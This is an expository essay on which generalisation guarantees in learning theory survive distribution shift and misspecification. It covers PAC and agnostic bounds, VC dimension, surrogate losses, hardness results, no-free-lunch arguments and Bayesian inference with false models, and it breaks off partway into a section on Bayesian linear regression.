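# Which Generalisation Guarantees Survive Distribution Shift and Model Misspecification

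## What does a generalisation guarantee promise, and on what conditions?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule fitted to past examples will also do well on new ones. The maker of a spam filter, for example, collects old messages, each with an input (the text) and a label (spam or not spam), picks the rule that sorts them best, and runs it on new, unlabelled messages. Success on the new messages is called generalisation, and a generalisation guarantee is a theorem that gives an upper limit, in advance, on how often the rule will err on them.

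Most generalisation guarantees require the new examples to come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, and some also require one of the rules the learner considers to be exactly right. A failure of the first condition is called distribution shift, and a failure of the second is called misspecification. Both are common. For example, spammers change their wording once a filter catches it, and no list of keywords captures exactly what spam is.

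P is the distribution that produces the training examples, Q is the distribution that produces the test examples, and n is the number of training examples. For a rule h, err_P(h) is the probability that h mislabels an example drawn from P.

### Five choices

To state a guarantee, a theorist must specify five things. The update rule is the procedure that turns data into predictions. The data regime specifies whether the data arrive all at once or one at a time, and whether they are drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules that the learner chooses from or is judged against. The loss measures how bad a wrong prediction is; the most common, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The success criterion defines what counts as having learned.

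Ben-David, Benedek and Mansour (1989) proposed an early scheme for sorting frameworks in this way in *A Parametrization Scheme for Classifying Models of Learnability*. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2011) list three respects in which their learning models differ, including whether data reach the learner in one batch or online. The table applies the five choices to four frameworks. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

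| Framework | Update rule | Data regime | Hypothesis class | Loss | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | Pick a rule that fits every training example | n independent draws from P | Contains the right rule | Zero-one | With high probability, err_P(h) is at most ε |
| Agnostic PAC | Pick the rule with the smallest training loss | n independent draws from P | A benchmark, perhaps with no right rule in it | Zero-one or another bounded loss | With high probability, err_P(h) is at most opt + ε |
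| Bayesian | Reweight the models by Bayes' rule | Usually independent draws from one distribution | Probability models with prior weights | Usually logarithmic | The weight gathers on the true model, or predictions approach the truth |
| Online | Predict, see the label, revise, repeat | Any sequence at all | A benchmark of fixed rules | Usually bounded | Small regret |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means picking the rule in H with the smallest average loss on the training data. In the table's PAC row, this amounts to picking a rule with no training mistakes. The quantity opt is the smallest error under P that any rule in H achieves. Regret is the learner's total loss over a sequence minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight.

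The PAC criterion is the only one of the four that bounds the error itself after a stated number of examples. Agnostic and online guarantees compare the learner with the best rule in H, which may itself predict poorly.

### Valiant's model

The PAC framework goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which concepts a machine could learn without being explicitly programmed to recognise them. His learner can call two routines. One returns random positive examples of the concept, drawn from an arbitrary distribution, and the other reports whether a given input is an example. A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm, in a polynomial number of steps, outputs with high probability a program that never accepts a wrong input and misses only a small fraction of the positive ones. Valiant used one parameter for both the probability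 and the fraction. Later definitions split it into δ, the permitted chance of failure, and ε, the permitted error. They also usually allow mistakes in both directions and drop the second routine, so the learner has only a random labelled sample.

Valiant's own illustration is an urn with a great many marbles of S kinds. He asks how many marbles one must draw for the kinds seen to account for at least 99 per cent of the marbles in the urn. If every marble is of a different kind, a small sample is nearly worthless. With S kinds, he proved that 200 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough with probability above 99 per cent, whatever the frequencies of the kinds. For ten kinds, that is about 2,900 draws. A kind that never turned up is probably rare in the urn, so missing it does little harm if later draws come from the same urn. This reasoning fails for a different urn, where the missed kinds may be common.

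The literature calls guarantees of this sort "distribution-free", meaning that the same sample size is enough for every possible P. Training and test data must still come from the same P, so the term does not imply immunity to distribution shift. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, considered cases between Valiant's model and one in which the theorist fixes P beforehand, allowing P to be any member of a given family. Such variants change how much the learner can assume about P, but still require it to be the same for training and test.

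### The simplest bound, step by step

The PAC guarantee for a finite class H has a proof of a few lines. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives it in compressed form, and the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives it in full. Suppose some rule f in H gives every input its true label. The learner receives n inputs drawn independently from P and labelled by f, and outputs any rule in H that fits them all.

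1. Call a rule bad if its error under P exceeds ε. On one random example, a bad rule agrees with f with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply. A given bad rule fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of them fits the whole sample is no larger than the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"), hence at most |H| e^(−εn).
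4. The learner always has something to output, because f itself fits the sample. It can output a bad rule only if some bad rule fits too. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With such an n, the learner's rule has err_P(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ is unavoidable because a random sample may be unrepresentative, such as one example repeated many times, and the ε is unavoidable because even a representative sample will miss some fine detail of P.

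For a class of 2^20 rules (about a million, the number that 20 bits can encode), with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 1,686 examples. With that many examples, any single bad rule has a chance of roughly 4 in 100 million of fitting all of them, and a million such chances add up to less than 0.05.

In this formula, doubling the number of rules adds 69 to the number of examples required, and cutting δ to a tenth adds 230, but halving ε doubles the total. Because the formula depends on the class only through the logarithm of its size, very large classes are learnable in principle. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10^9 bits can implement. At the same ε and δ, however, that class requires about 69 billion examples, so the guarantee, though true, is of no use to anyone with an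 ordinary data set.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting the rules in H doesn't work when H is infinite, as it is for any class with a real-valued parameter. The guarantee then depends on how many different labellings the rules can produce on a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and exclude the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4, and half-spaces in k dimensions have k + 1. The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a family of sine waves whose only parameter is frequency and whose VC dimension is infinite.

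Blumer and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable in the PAC sense if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. Any learner that outputs a rule in H consistent with the sample then succeeds once

n ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

The bound is within a logarithmic factor in 1/ε of the best possible. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, showed that every learner needs on the order of (ln(1/δ) + d)/ε examples.

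If d is infinite, H shatters sets of every size, and no n is large enough to guarantee a low error. Suppose H shatters a set of 2n points and P is uniform on them. After n examples, at least half of the points remain unseen. Whatever labels the learner has seen, H contains a rule for every way of labelling the rest, so the learner can only guess. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David formalise this argument as a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that for any learner, some rule in H will leave it with an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the sample.

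### Learning a threshold

A simple infinite class is the set of thresholds on the interval [0,1]. The rule h_a labels an input x as 1 if x < a and 0 otherwise. For example, x could be the dryness of soil on a scale from 0 to 1, and the label could be whether a seed sprouts. The VC dimension is 1 because thresholds can label a single point either way, but no threshold can label the smaller of two points 0 and the larger 1.

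Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and P is uniform on [0,1]. ERM sets its threshold a anywhere between the largest training input with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. Its error is the probability that an input falls between a and 0.5, which is |a − 0.5| because P is uniform.

An error of at most 0.01 is guaranteed if the sample contains an example between 0.49 and 0.50 and another between 0.50 and 0.51, because these bound the threshold on both sides. With ε = 0.01, each band is empty with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that at least one is empty is at most 2(1 − ε)^n. This falls below δ once n ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε, which is 369 examples for δ = 0.05. The general VC bound with d = 1 gives about 8,280, more than twenty times as many, as is usual for a theorem that has to cover every class of the same dimension. The direct argument works for any P, evenly spread or not, provided the bands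 are defined by probability rather than length.

### Where the proof uses its conditions

The finite-class proof calls on an assumption in three places, and the threshold shows what goes wrong at each.

Multiplying the probabilities to get (1 − ε)^n requires the examples to be drawn independently. Suppose the 369 soil readings all come from one field and cluster around 0.2. They then give little more information than a single reading would. Both bands around 0.5 are empty, so the learner may classify every training example correctly and still put its threshold far from the true one.

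**The test distribution must match the training distribution.** The guarantee defines a bad rule by its error under P, so its conclusion is about err_P(h). Using it to predict test error requires the further assumption that the test distribution Q equals P. Suppose the learned threshold is a = 0.495, with an error of 0.005 under P. If the test inputs are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, a quarter of them lie between 0.495 and 0.5, so the error rises to 0.25 even though the true threshold is still 0.5.

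The problem is worse when the test inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "cat or dog" and the rule "cat or dog, but swap the answers if that pixel is yellow" fit the training data equally well, yet they disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. More data from P would not distinguish the two rules, and the PAC theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Few people would expect a real network to learn the second rule, so the example mainly shows how much the theorem leaves unexplained.

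Shift comes in several kinds, and researchers name them inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that some papers define "covariate shift" as a shift in which the relation between input and label stays fixed, while another defines it as one in which that relation changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definitions, slightly simplified, follow.

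- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of inputs changes, while the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. The test inputs crowd around 0.5 and the true threshold stays put.
- **Label shift** (their "prior probability shift"): the frequencies of the labels change, while the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. A disease becomes commoner and its symptoms remain what they were.
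- **Concept shift:** the distribution of the label given the input changes. The true threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6, and a rule that was perfect now errs on a tenth of evenly spread inputs.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues relate the kinds of shift to whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In card fraud, the customer's behaviour (the input) determines the label, so covariate shift is the natural concern. In diagnosis, the disease (the label) produces the symptoms, so the natural concern is label shift. The difference matters in practice because label shift usually changes how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose a cough occurs in 80 per cent of the sick and 10 per cent of the healthy. If 5 per cent of patients are sick, a coughing patient is sick with probability 0.30; if 30 per cent are sick, the probability is 0.77. A rule that rightly sent coughing patients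 home at the lower rate of illness would be wrong at the higher one. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues called concept shift the hardest of the three kinds, and thought it impossible to deal with a simultaneous change in the inputs and in their relation to the label.

**The target in the class.** The learner is certain to find a rule that fits the sample only because f belongs to H, which makes the problem well-specified, or realisable. If no rule in H is exactly right, the problem is misspecified. For example, if the seeds also rot in wet soil and sprout only when dryness lies between 0.3 and 0.7, no threshold is exactly right. The best one, at 0.7, errs on every input below 0.3, so opt is 0.3 for evenly spread inputs, and more examples cannot bring the error lower. The PAC proof covers only rules that fit every example, and with a large sample H will almost surely contain none. Blumer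 and colleagues noted this difficulty and that noisy labels raise it as well. They pointed to an older kind of bound that allows for rules that fit the data imperfectly but needs more examples, with 1/ε² in place of 1/ε.

If H contains every rule on [0,1], it must contain the right one, but no distribution-free PAC guarantee is possible. This class shatters every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite and the no-free-lunch argument applies. To get such a guarantee, we have to exclude most rules before seeing the data, and we may exclude the right one.

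## What can still be promised when no rule in the class is right?

A learner whose class may lack the right rule can still aim to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. In the early 1990s David Haussler, and separately Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie, formalised this aim as agnostic learning, so called because it does not assume that H contains the right rule. For every distribution P of inputs and labels, an agnostic learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule h with err_P(h) ≤ opt + ε. Training and test examples must still come from the same P, but the guarantee holds even if the labels are noisy or depend on the input in a way that no rule in H captures.

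### The agnostic bound

Even the best rule may now make training mistakes, so the proof has to show that training error is a good estimate of true error for all the rules in the class at once. This property is called uniform convergence.

1. The training error of a single rule is an average of n independent losses, each 0 or 1, whose mean is err_P(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its mean, puts the chance of a gap larger than ε/2 at no more than 2e^(−nε²/2).
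2. By the union bound, the chance that any rule in H has such a gap is at most 2|H|e^(−nε²/2).
3. Suppose no rule has such a gap. The true error of ERM's rule is then at most its training error plus ε/2. Its training error is no larger than that of the best rule in H, which is at most opt + ε/2. Adding up, err_P(h) ≤ opt + ε.
4. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough that

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

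For the class of 2^20 rules, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 351,000 examples, against 1,686 when the right rule is in the class. Halving ε now quadruples the number. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, prove that ERM's expected excess risk, averaged over samples, is at most √(ln|H|/(2n)). This is a weaker criterion, and about 69,000 examples are enough for an expected excess of 0.01, but the number still grows as 1/ε². An infinite class of VC dimension d needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ.

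No better proof could remove the square in general. Suppose H has only two rules, "always 1" and "always 0", and slightly more than 50.5 per cent of examples have the label 1. The error rate of "always 0" is then just over 0.01 higher than that of "always 1". Working out which label is more common from a sample is like finding the bias of a nearly fair coin, and takes about 27,000 examples to get right with 95 per cent confidence. If one of the two rules were perfect, the PAC formula would require 369.

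### When fast rates return

The slow rate comes from the random variation in the losses. A loss that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one that uses this variance gives a sample size of the order of ln(|H|/δ) × (opt/ε² + 1/ε). A class that is only slightly wrong, with opt no larger than ε, therefore needs only a constant factor more examples than the PAC rate.

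Low-noise conditions also give fast rates. They require that, for most inputs, one label be clearly more likely than the other. A rule that differs from the best possible one on many inputs then has a noticeably higher error, so the learner can reject it with fewer samples. The required sample size is between 1/ε² and 1/ε, depending on the strength of the condition.

Low noise helps much less when the class is misspecified. Suppose, in the two-rule example, that the label is a fixed function of the input and equals 1 on slightly more than 50.5 per cent of inputs. There is no noise, yet the sampled labels behave like the same biased coin and the learner still needs 27,000 examples. It needs this many because the two rules have nearly equal error rates but disagree on many inputs, which can happen without any noise when the class is wrong. Low noise therefore restores the fast rate when the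 best rule in H is also the best possible rule, or close to it.

Under squared loss, (prediction − label)², a learner can avoid the tie by predicting a value between 0 and 1. Choosing between "always 0" and "always 1" is as slow as before, because their expected losses are about 0.505 and 0.495. But a convex class contains every weighted average of its members, so one that contains these two predictors also contains every constant from 0 to 1. If the learner predicts the average training label, its excess risk is the squared distance between that average and the true frequency of 1s, and about 100 examples bring this below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. In any convex class, a predictor's excess risk is at least its mean squared distance from the best predictor in the class, so two nearly optimal predictors cannot differ widely. If H is not convex, an improper learner (one that may output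 a predictor outside H) can achieve a similar rate by averaging members of H, with excess risk of order ln|H|/n.

### Convex substitutes for classification error

These sample sizes apply to a learner that can find the rule with the fewest training mistakes. For halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on, this search is NP-hard in general, and few computer scientists expect an efficient algorithm for it. Practitioners usually minimise a convex surrogate for the number of mistakes instead. With labels of +1 and −1, the classifier gives each input a score and predicts the score's sign. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

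Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, constructed a simple case in which this goes badly wrong. Filled in with numbers, it has 1,000 examples on a line:

- 495 at x = 0.005 with label +1, and 495 at x = −0.005 with label −1;
- 5 at x = −1 with label +1, and 5 at x = 1 with label −1.

The rule "positive to the right of zero" makes 10 mistakes on the 1,000 examples. Minimising the average hinge loss of the score wx instead gives w = −1, which misclassifies 990 of them. The average loss at w = −1 is 0.995, whereas every positive w gives an average above 1, because it adds more loss on the ten distant examples than it removes on the 990 near zero. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the same can happen with any convex surrogate. The surrogate's minimiser can have an error arbitrarily close to 1 however small the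 error of the best halfspace is, provided it is above zero.

The damage is limited if most examples lie well away from the boundary. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and that some halfspace classifies all but a fraction ν of them correctly and at a distance of at least M from its boundary. The hinge-loss minimiser then misclassifies at most a fraction (1/M + 1)ν of the examples, and no convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of about two. With ν = 0.01 and M = 1/9, the limit is 10 per cent. In the example above, M is 0.005 and the formula gives 201 per cent, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Exponential loss is much worse, since its worst-case error grows exponentially with 1/M until it levels off.

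Older theory shows that, for common surrogates, driving the loss down to the lowest value any function can reach also minimises classification error. *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption* treats excess hinge loss as a reasonable proxy for excess error in this sense. But both excesses are measured from the best of all possible rules, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, the result is relevant only if the class contains that rule. If it doesn't, the member of the class with the lowest surrogate loss can be far from the member with the lowest error.

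### The cost in computing time

If a perfect halfspace exists, linear programming can find one quickly. *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2014) reports that when none exists and the inputs are unrestricted, the best efficient algorithms then known guaranteed only an error of roughly d times opt, where d is the number of input dimensions. With 100 dimensions and an opt of 0.01, this gives an error bound of about 1, which is uninformative.

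Theorists therefore often assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and leave the labels arbitrary. Even then, reaching opt + ε takes a lot of computation. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²) for statistical-query algorithms, where Ω means "at least a constant times". These algorithms use averages over the distribution, each accurate to within some tolerance, instead of individual examples. Many standard methods, including gradient descent, can work this way.

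The exponent comes from how hard it is to approximate a halfspace with a polynomial. Under Gaussian inputs, getting within an average distance ε of a function that jumps from −1 to +1 takes a polynomial of degree about 1/ε². Diakonikolas and colleagues used linear programming duality to show that when no low-degree polynomial comes close, the inputs can be labelled so that the labels correlate with a halfspace but no low-degree test can distinguish them from pure noise. If this pattern lies along a random direction in d dimensions, a statistical-query algorithm needs either extremely precise answers or exponentially many queries to detect it.

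The best known algorithm has a matching running time. It fits a polynomial of that degree to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, then applies a cut-off to get a yes-or-no rule. A polynomial of degree r in d variables has on the order of d^r coefficients, so for ε = 0.1 the exponent of d is around 100, ignoring constants. On the order of d/ε² examples contain enough information to pick a good halfspace, but no known method finds one in reasonable time.

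A statistical-query bound does not rule out a better algorithm that works on individual examples, as Gaussian elimination does on equations. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) makes such an algorithm less likely. Its result assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that Learning With Errors is hard, which roughly means that noisy linear equations are hard to tell from random ones. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind reaches opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), for any c > 0, even for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. This rules out an excess that shrinks with d at this rate, but not a fixed excess ε, which the polynomial method achieves in polynomial time with an exponent that depends on ε.

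A target slightly weaker than opt + ε is easier to reach. Daniely showed that for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, an algorithm can reach (1 + μ)opt + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for any fixed μ > 0. It first finds a rough halfspace, whose boundary must be near the best one, and then runs the slow polynomial fit only on a narrow strip around that boundary. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) gives a counterpart algorithm for Gaussian inputs, and its output is itself a halfspace. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that the lower bounds for opt + ε therefore do not apply to guarantees that allow a multiple of opt.

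With μ = 0.1, an opt of 0.02 becomes 0.022, which hardly matters, while an opt of 0.3 becomes 0.33. The learner can make μ smaller, but the exponent of d grows roughly as 1/μ², so matching opt + ε when opt is large brings back nearly the full exponent.

### What a guarantee relative to a class justifies

All the bounds above compare the learner with the best rule in a class that somebody chose. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, has led some to doubt that such comparisons justify anything. It shows that every learning algorithm has an average error of exactly 1/2 on inputs that did not occur in training, when all possible ways of labelling the inputs are given equal weight.

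Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features, and so come in eight kinds. A learner tastes six kinds and predicts whether the other two are tasty. Four labellings of those two remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its average accuracy is 1/2. All learners are equal only in this average, which gives every labelling the same weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem of the same name establishes only that each learner fails on some problem.

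The sceptical reading is that no standard algorithm has any formal justification. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues for this by comparing cross-validation, which picks the candidate algorithm that performs best on data held back from training, with anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that performs worst. Wolpert grants that hardly any scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but maintains that without an assumption about which problems occur, there is no a priori reason to prefer cross-validation.

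One objection is that the equal weights assume learning is impossible, because if every labelling is equally probable, either label is equally likely for an unseen input, whatever the learner has seen. Wolpert answers that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool and does not believe in it, and that he has a parallel result that averages over the possible distributions of problems. In his view, users of an algorithm must show that the real distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the parallel result just gives equal weights to the distributions instead of the problems, and that Wolpert gives no reason to think that learning problems have an objective distribution. I think they are right about the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, which depends entirely on the weights.

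The weaker conclusion, that no algorithm does well on every problem, can be proved without assigning weights to problems. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) considers learners that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every learner succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this weaker conclusion but deny that it undermines standard methods. The conclusion applies to algorithms whose only input is data. ERM also takes a class H, which contains the user's assumptions about the problem. We can ask ERM to do well relative to whatever class it receives, and the agnostic bound shows that it does. With 2^20 rules and 69,000 examples, ERM's expected error is within 0.01 of the best rule's error. The expected error of "anti-ERM", which picks the rule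 with the most training mistakes, is within 0.01 of the worst rule's error.

This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because, under his equal weights, the best and worst rules in a class of this size both tend to have errors close to 1/2 when unseen inputs far outnumber the sample. ERM beats anti-ERM only when the best rule in the class has noticeably lower error than the worst.

Wolpert objects to guarantees of this kind for two reasons. First, they count error on all inputs, including those already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this rarely matters. With 40 yes-or-no features, uniformly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples, the expected error on all inputs differs from the expected error on unseen inputs by less than about one in a million. Second, the guarantees hold the unknown target fixed and average over possible data sets, although the learner knows the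 data and not the target. This objection is part of the long-standing dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald's calculation does not settle.

A justification relative to H is worth little if opt is large. In the example of the seeds that also rot in wet soil, ERM over thresholds approaches an error of 0.3 and still succeeds by the agnostic criterion. ERM over intervals would approach zero error, though intervals have a slightly larger VC dimension. Both methods have the same model-relative justification, so it gives no reason to choose intervals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that adopting a class means assuming it contains a rule with an error well below 1/2, small enough to be useful.

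The data can help test that assumption. Under uniform convergence the training error of every rule is within ε/2 of its true error, so a training error near 0.3 shows that thresholds are a poor class and that the learner should try another. Cross-validation makes this systematic. The simplest version trains m candidates on half the data and compares them on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald bound its expected excess error over the best candidate by √(ln m/n), which is 0.026 for a thousand candidates and 10,000 examples. Someone still has to choose the candidates, and all of them may be poor, but the comparison will reveal that.

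These checks rely on the assumption that the examples are independent draws from P, and enlarging H does not relax it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that defending this assumption requires a further inductive argument with its own assumptions, and that the regress ends in David Hume's problem of what justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones.

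## Where does a Bayesian learner end up when all its models are false?

A Bayesian learner weights every member of its class H instead of picking one. The members are now probability models, each of which assigns a probability to any possible data. The learner starts with a prior weight on each model, multiplies it by the probability the model assigned to the observed data (the likelihood), and rescales the products to sum to 1. The new weights are the posterior. The learner predicts the next observation by averaging the models' predictions with these weights.

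### When the prior gives the truth some weight

A Bayesian learner has three models of a fair coin, which put the probability of heads at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its prior gives the correct model a weight of only 1/1,000 and splits the rest equally between the other two. If 100 tosses produce 55 heads, the posterior odds for the correct model over the 0.8 model, the next most probable, are already about 9,600 to 1.

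Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if the models can be distinguished with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter value, except perhaps for a set of values with prior probability zero. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result about predictions, known as the merging of opinions. If a Bayesian assigns positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, then with probability 1 the Bayesian's forecasts of the whole remaining future approach the true probabilities, and two such Bayesians come to agree. The data need not be independent. Any positive prior weight on the true model satisfies this condition, because the Bayesian's probability for an event is then at least that weight times the true probability.

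The condition can fail completely when the correct model is missing. If the coin is fair but the learner's only remaining models give heads a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, the learner assigns probability 0 to the event "half of all tosses land heads in the long run", which has true probability 1.

### Two false models of a fair coin

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, work through this case with equal prior weights on two models, which give heads a probability of 0.8 and 0.2. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds are 4^(heads − tails). With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails is a random walk whose standard deviation after n tosses is √n. After 100 tosses, one standard deviation is a lead of 10, which gives odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. The odds favour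 one model or the other by at least that much in about 37 per cent of runs, and by at least 256 to 1 in about 76 per cent.

The two models are equally wrong, so this confidence is unjustified, and more tosses do not remove it. The walk keeps returning to zero and the favoured model keeps changing, but less and less often. On average, there are about seven ties in the first 100 tosses and 79 in the first 10,000. An equal mixture of the models would predict heads with probability exactly 0.5, but the posterior weights are close to equal only around the ties.

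### The closest model

When one false model is closer than the others to the data distribution P in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the posterior usually concentrates on it. The divergence of model k from P is the average, over data from P, of ln(p(x)/p_k(x)), where p(x) and p_k(x) are the probabilities of x under P and the model. Each observation adds ln(p_a(x)/p_b(x)) to the log-odds of model a over model b. By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches the divergence of b minus the divergence of a. If a is closer, its log-odds grow in proportion to the number of observations, and the prior's influence fades.

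For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the 0.8 model is closer to the truth than the 0.2 model, and its natural log odds over that model grow by about 0.28 per toss on average. After 100 tosses, the odds in its favour are typically around a trillion to one. After 50 tosses, though, the 0.2 model is still level or ahead in about a tenth of runs. In the long run the learner predicts heads with probability 0.8, although the true probability is 0.6.

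Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of models. The set may have several members, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any distribution over them. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions for convergence to a single point without assuming that any of the models is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extended the theory to classes with infinitely many parameters. The posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence, at a rate that depends on the richness of the class and on the prior weight near those models. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, the conditions in such theorems are substantially stronger than those for a correct model.

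The closest model is sometimes useful despite being false. For instance, a bell curve fitted to data of another shape still has the correct mean. In other cases, the parameter of the closest model does not correspond to any real quantity.

### Intervals of the wrong width

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that if the model is correct and there is enough data, the posterior is close to a bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability). The curve's width matches how much that estimate varies from sample to sample, so an interval with 95 per cent posterior probability contains the true value in about 95 per cent of samples.

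If the model is false, the posterior is still close to a bell curve under suitable conditions, and its centre approaches the closest model, but its width may be wrong. V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood of one observation at the closest model, and Λ is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope there. After n observations, the posterior variance is approximately V⁻¹/n, while the estimate's actual variance is V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n, known as the "sandwich covariance". The two formulas agree when the model is correct, because Λ then equals V.

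Suppose the model is a bell curve with unknown mean and a standard deviation fixed at 1, but the data have a standard deviation of 2. Then V is 1, Λ is 4, and the posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√n, half the correct value. A 95 per cent interval contains the true mean in only about 67 per cent of samples, however large n is. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the real coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. The sandwich formula corrects the width, but the interval is still for the parameter of the closest model, which may not be of interest.

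### A guarantee that needs no true model

One Bayesian guarantee holds even when every model is false. It concerns log loss, which is −ln of the probability the learner gave to the observed outcome. Let w_k be the prior weight of model k.

1. The learner's probability for a whole sequence of data is the weighted sum M(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w_j p_j(x₁…xₙ).
2. No term in the sum is negative, so M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w_k p_k(x₁…xₙ) for every model k.
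3. Taking −ln of both sides gives −ln M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln p_k(x₁…xₙ) + ln(1/w_k).
4. M(x₁…xₙ) is the product of the learner's successive predictions, each made with the posterior of the moment. The left side is therefore the learner's total log loss.

So the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any model k by at most ln(1/w_k). With 1,000 equally weighted models, the excess is at most about 6.9, whether the sequence has a hundred observations or a million. If one of the models is true, the expected total excess over its loss is bounded, so the mixture's predictions must approach the true probabilities.

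The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if the distribution changes halfway through, provided the learner keeps observing each outcome and updating. This is a regret bound, and such bounds are harder to obtain for losses other than log loss. With continuous parameters no single model has a positive weight, but Grünwald and van Ommen give a counterpart for regular classes. The expected excess is then about (k/2) ln n, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains the best distribution.

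The coin example shows that a learner can satisfy this bound and still predict poorly. Over 100 fair tosses, each of the two false models has an expected total log loss of 91.6. The Bayesian mixture's is about 86.7, well within the bound, but predicting 0.5 every time would give 69.3. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, a learner who trusted the posterior would pay almost 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss is heads, although the ticket is worth only 50p.

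### Low log loss with a large squared error

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment shows that the guarantee does not hold for another loss. The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 inputs. The class contained 51 linear models, one using the first k inputs for each k from 0 to 50. Each model assumed Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere.

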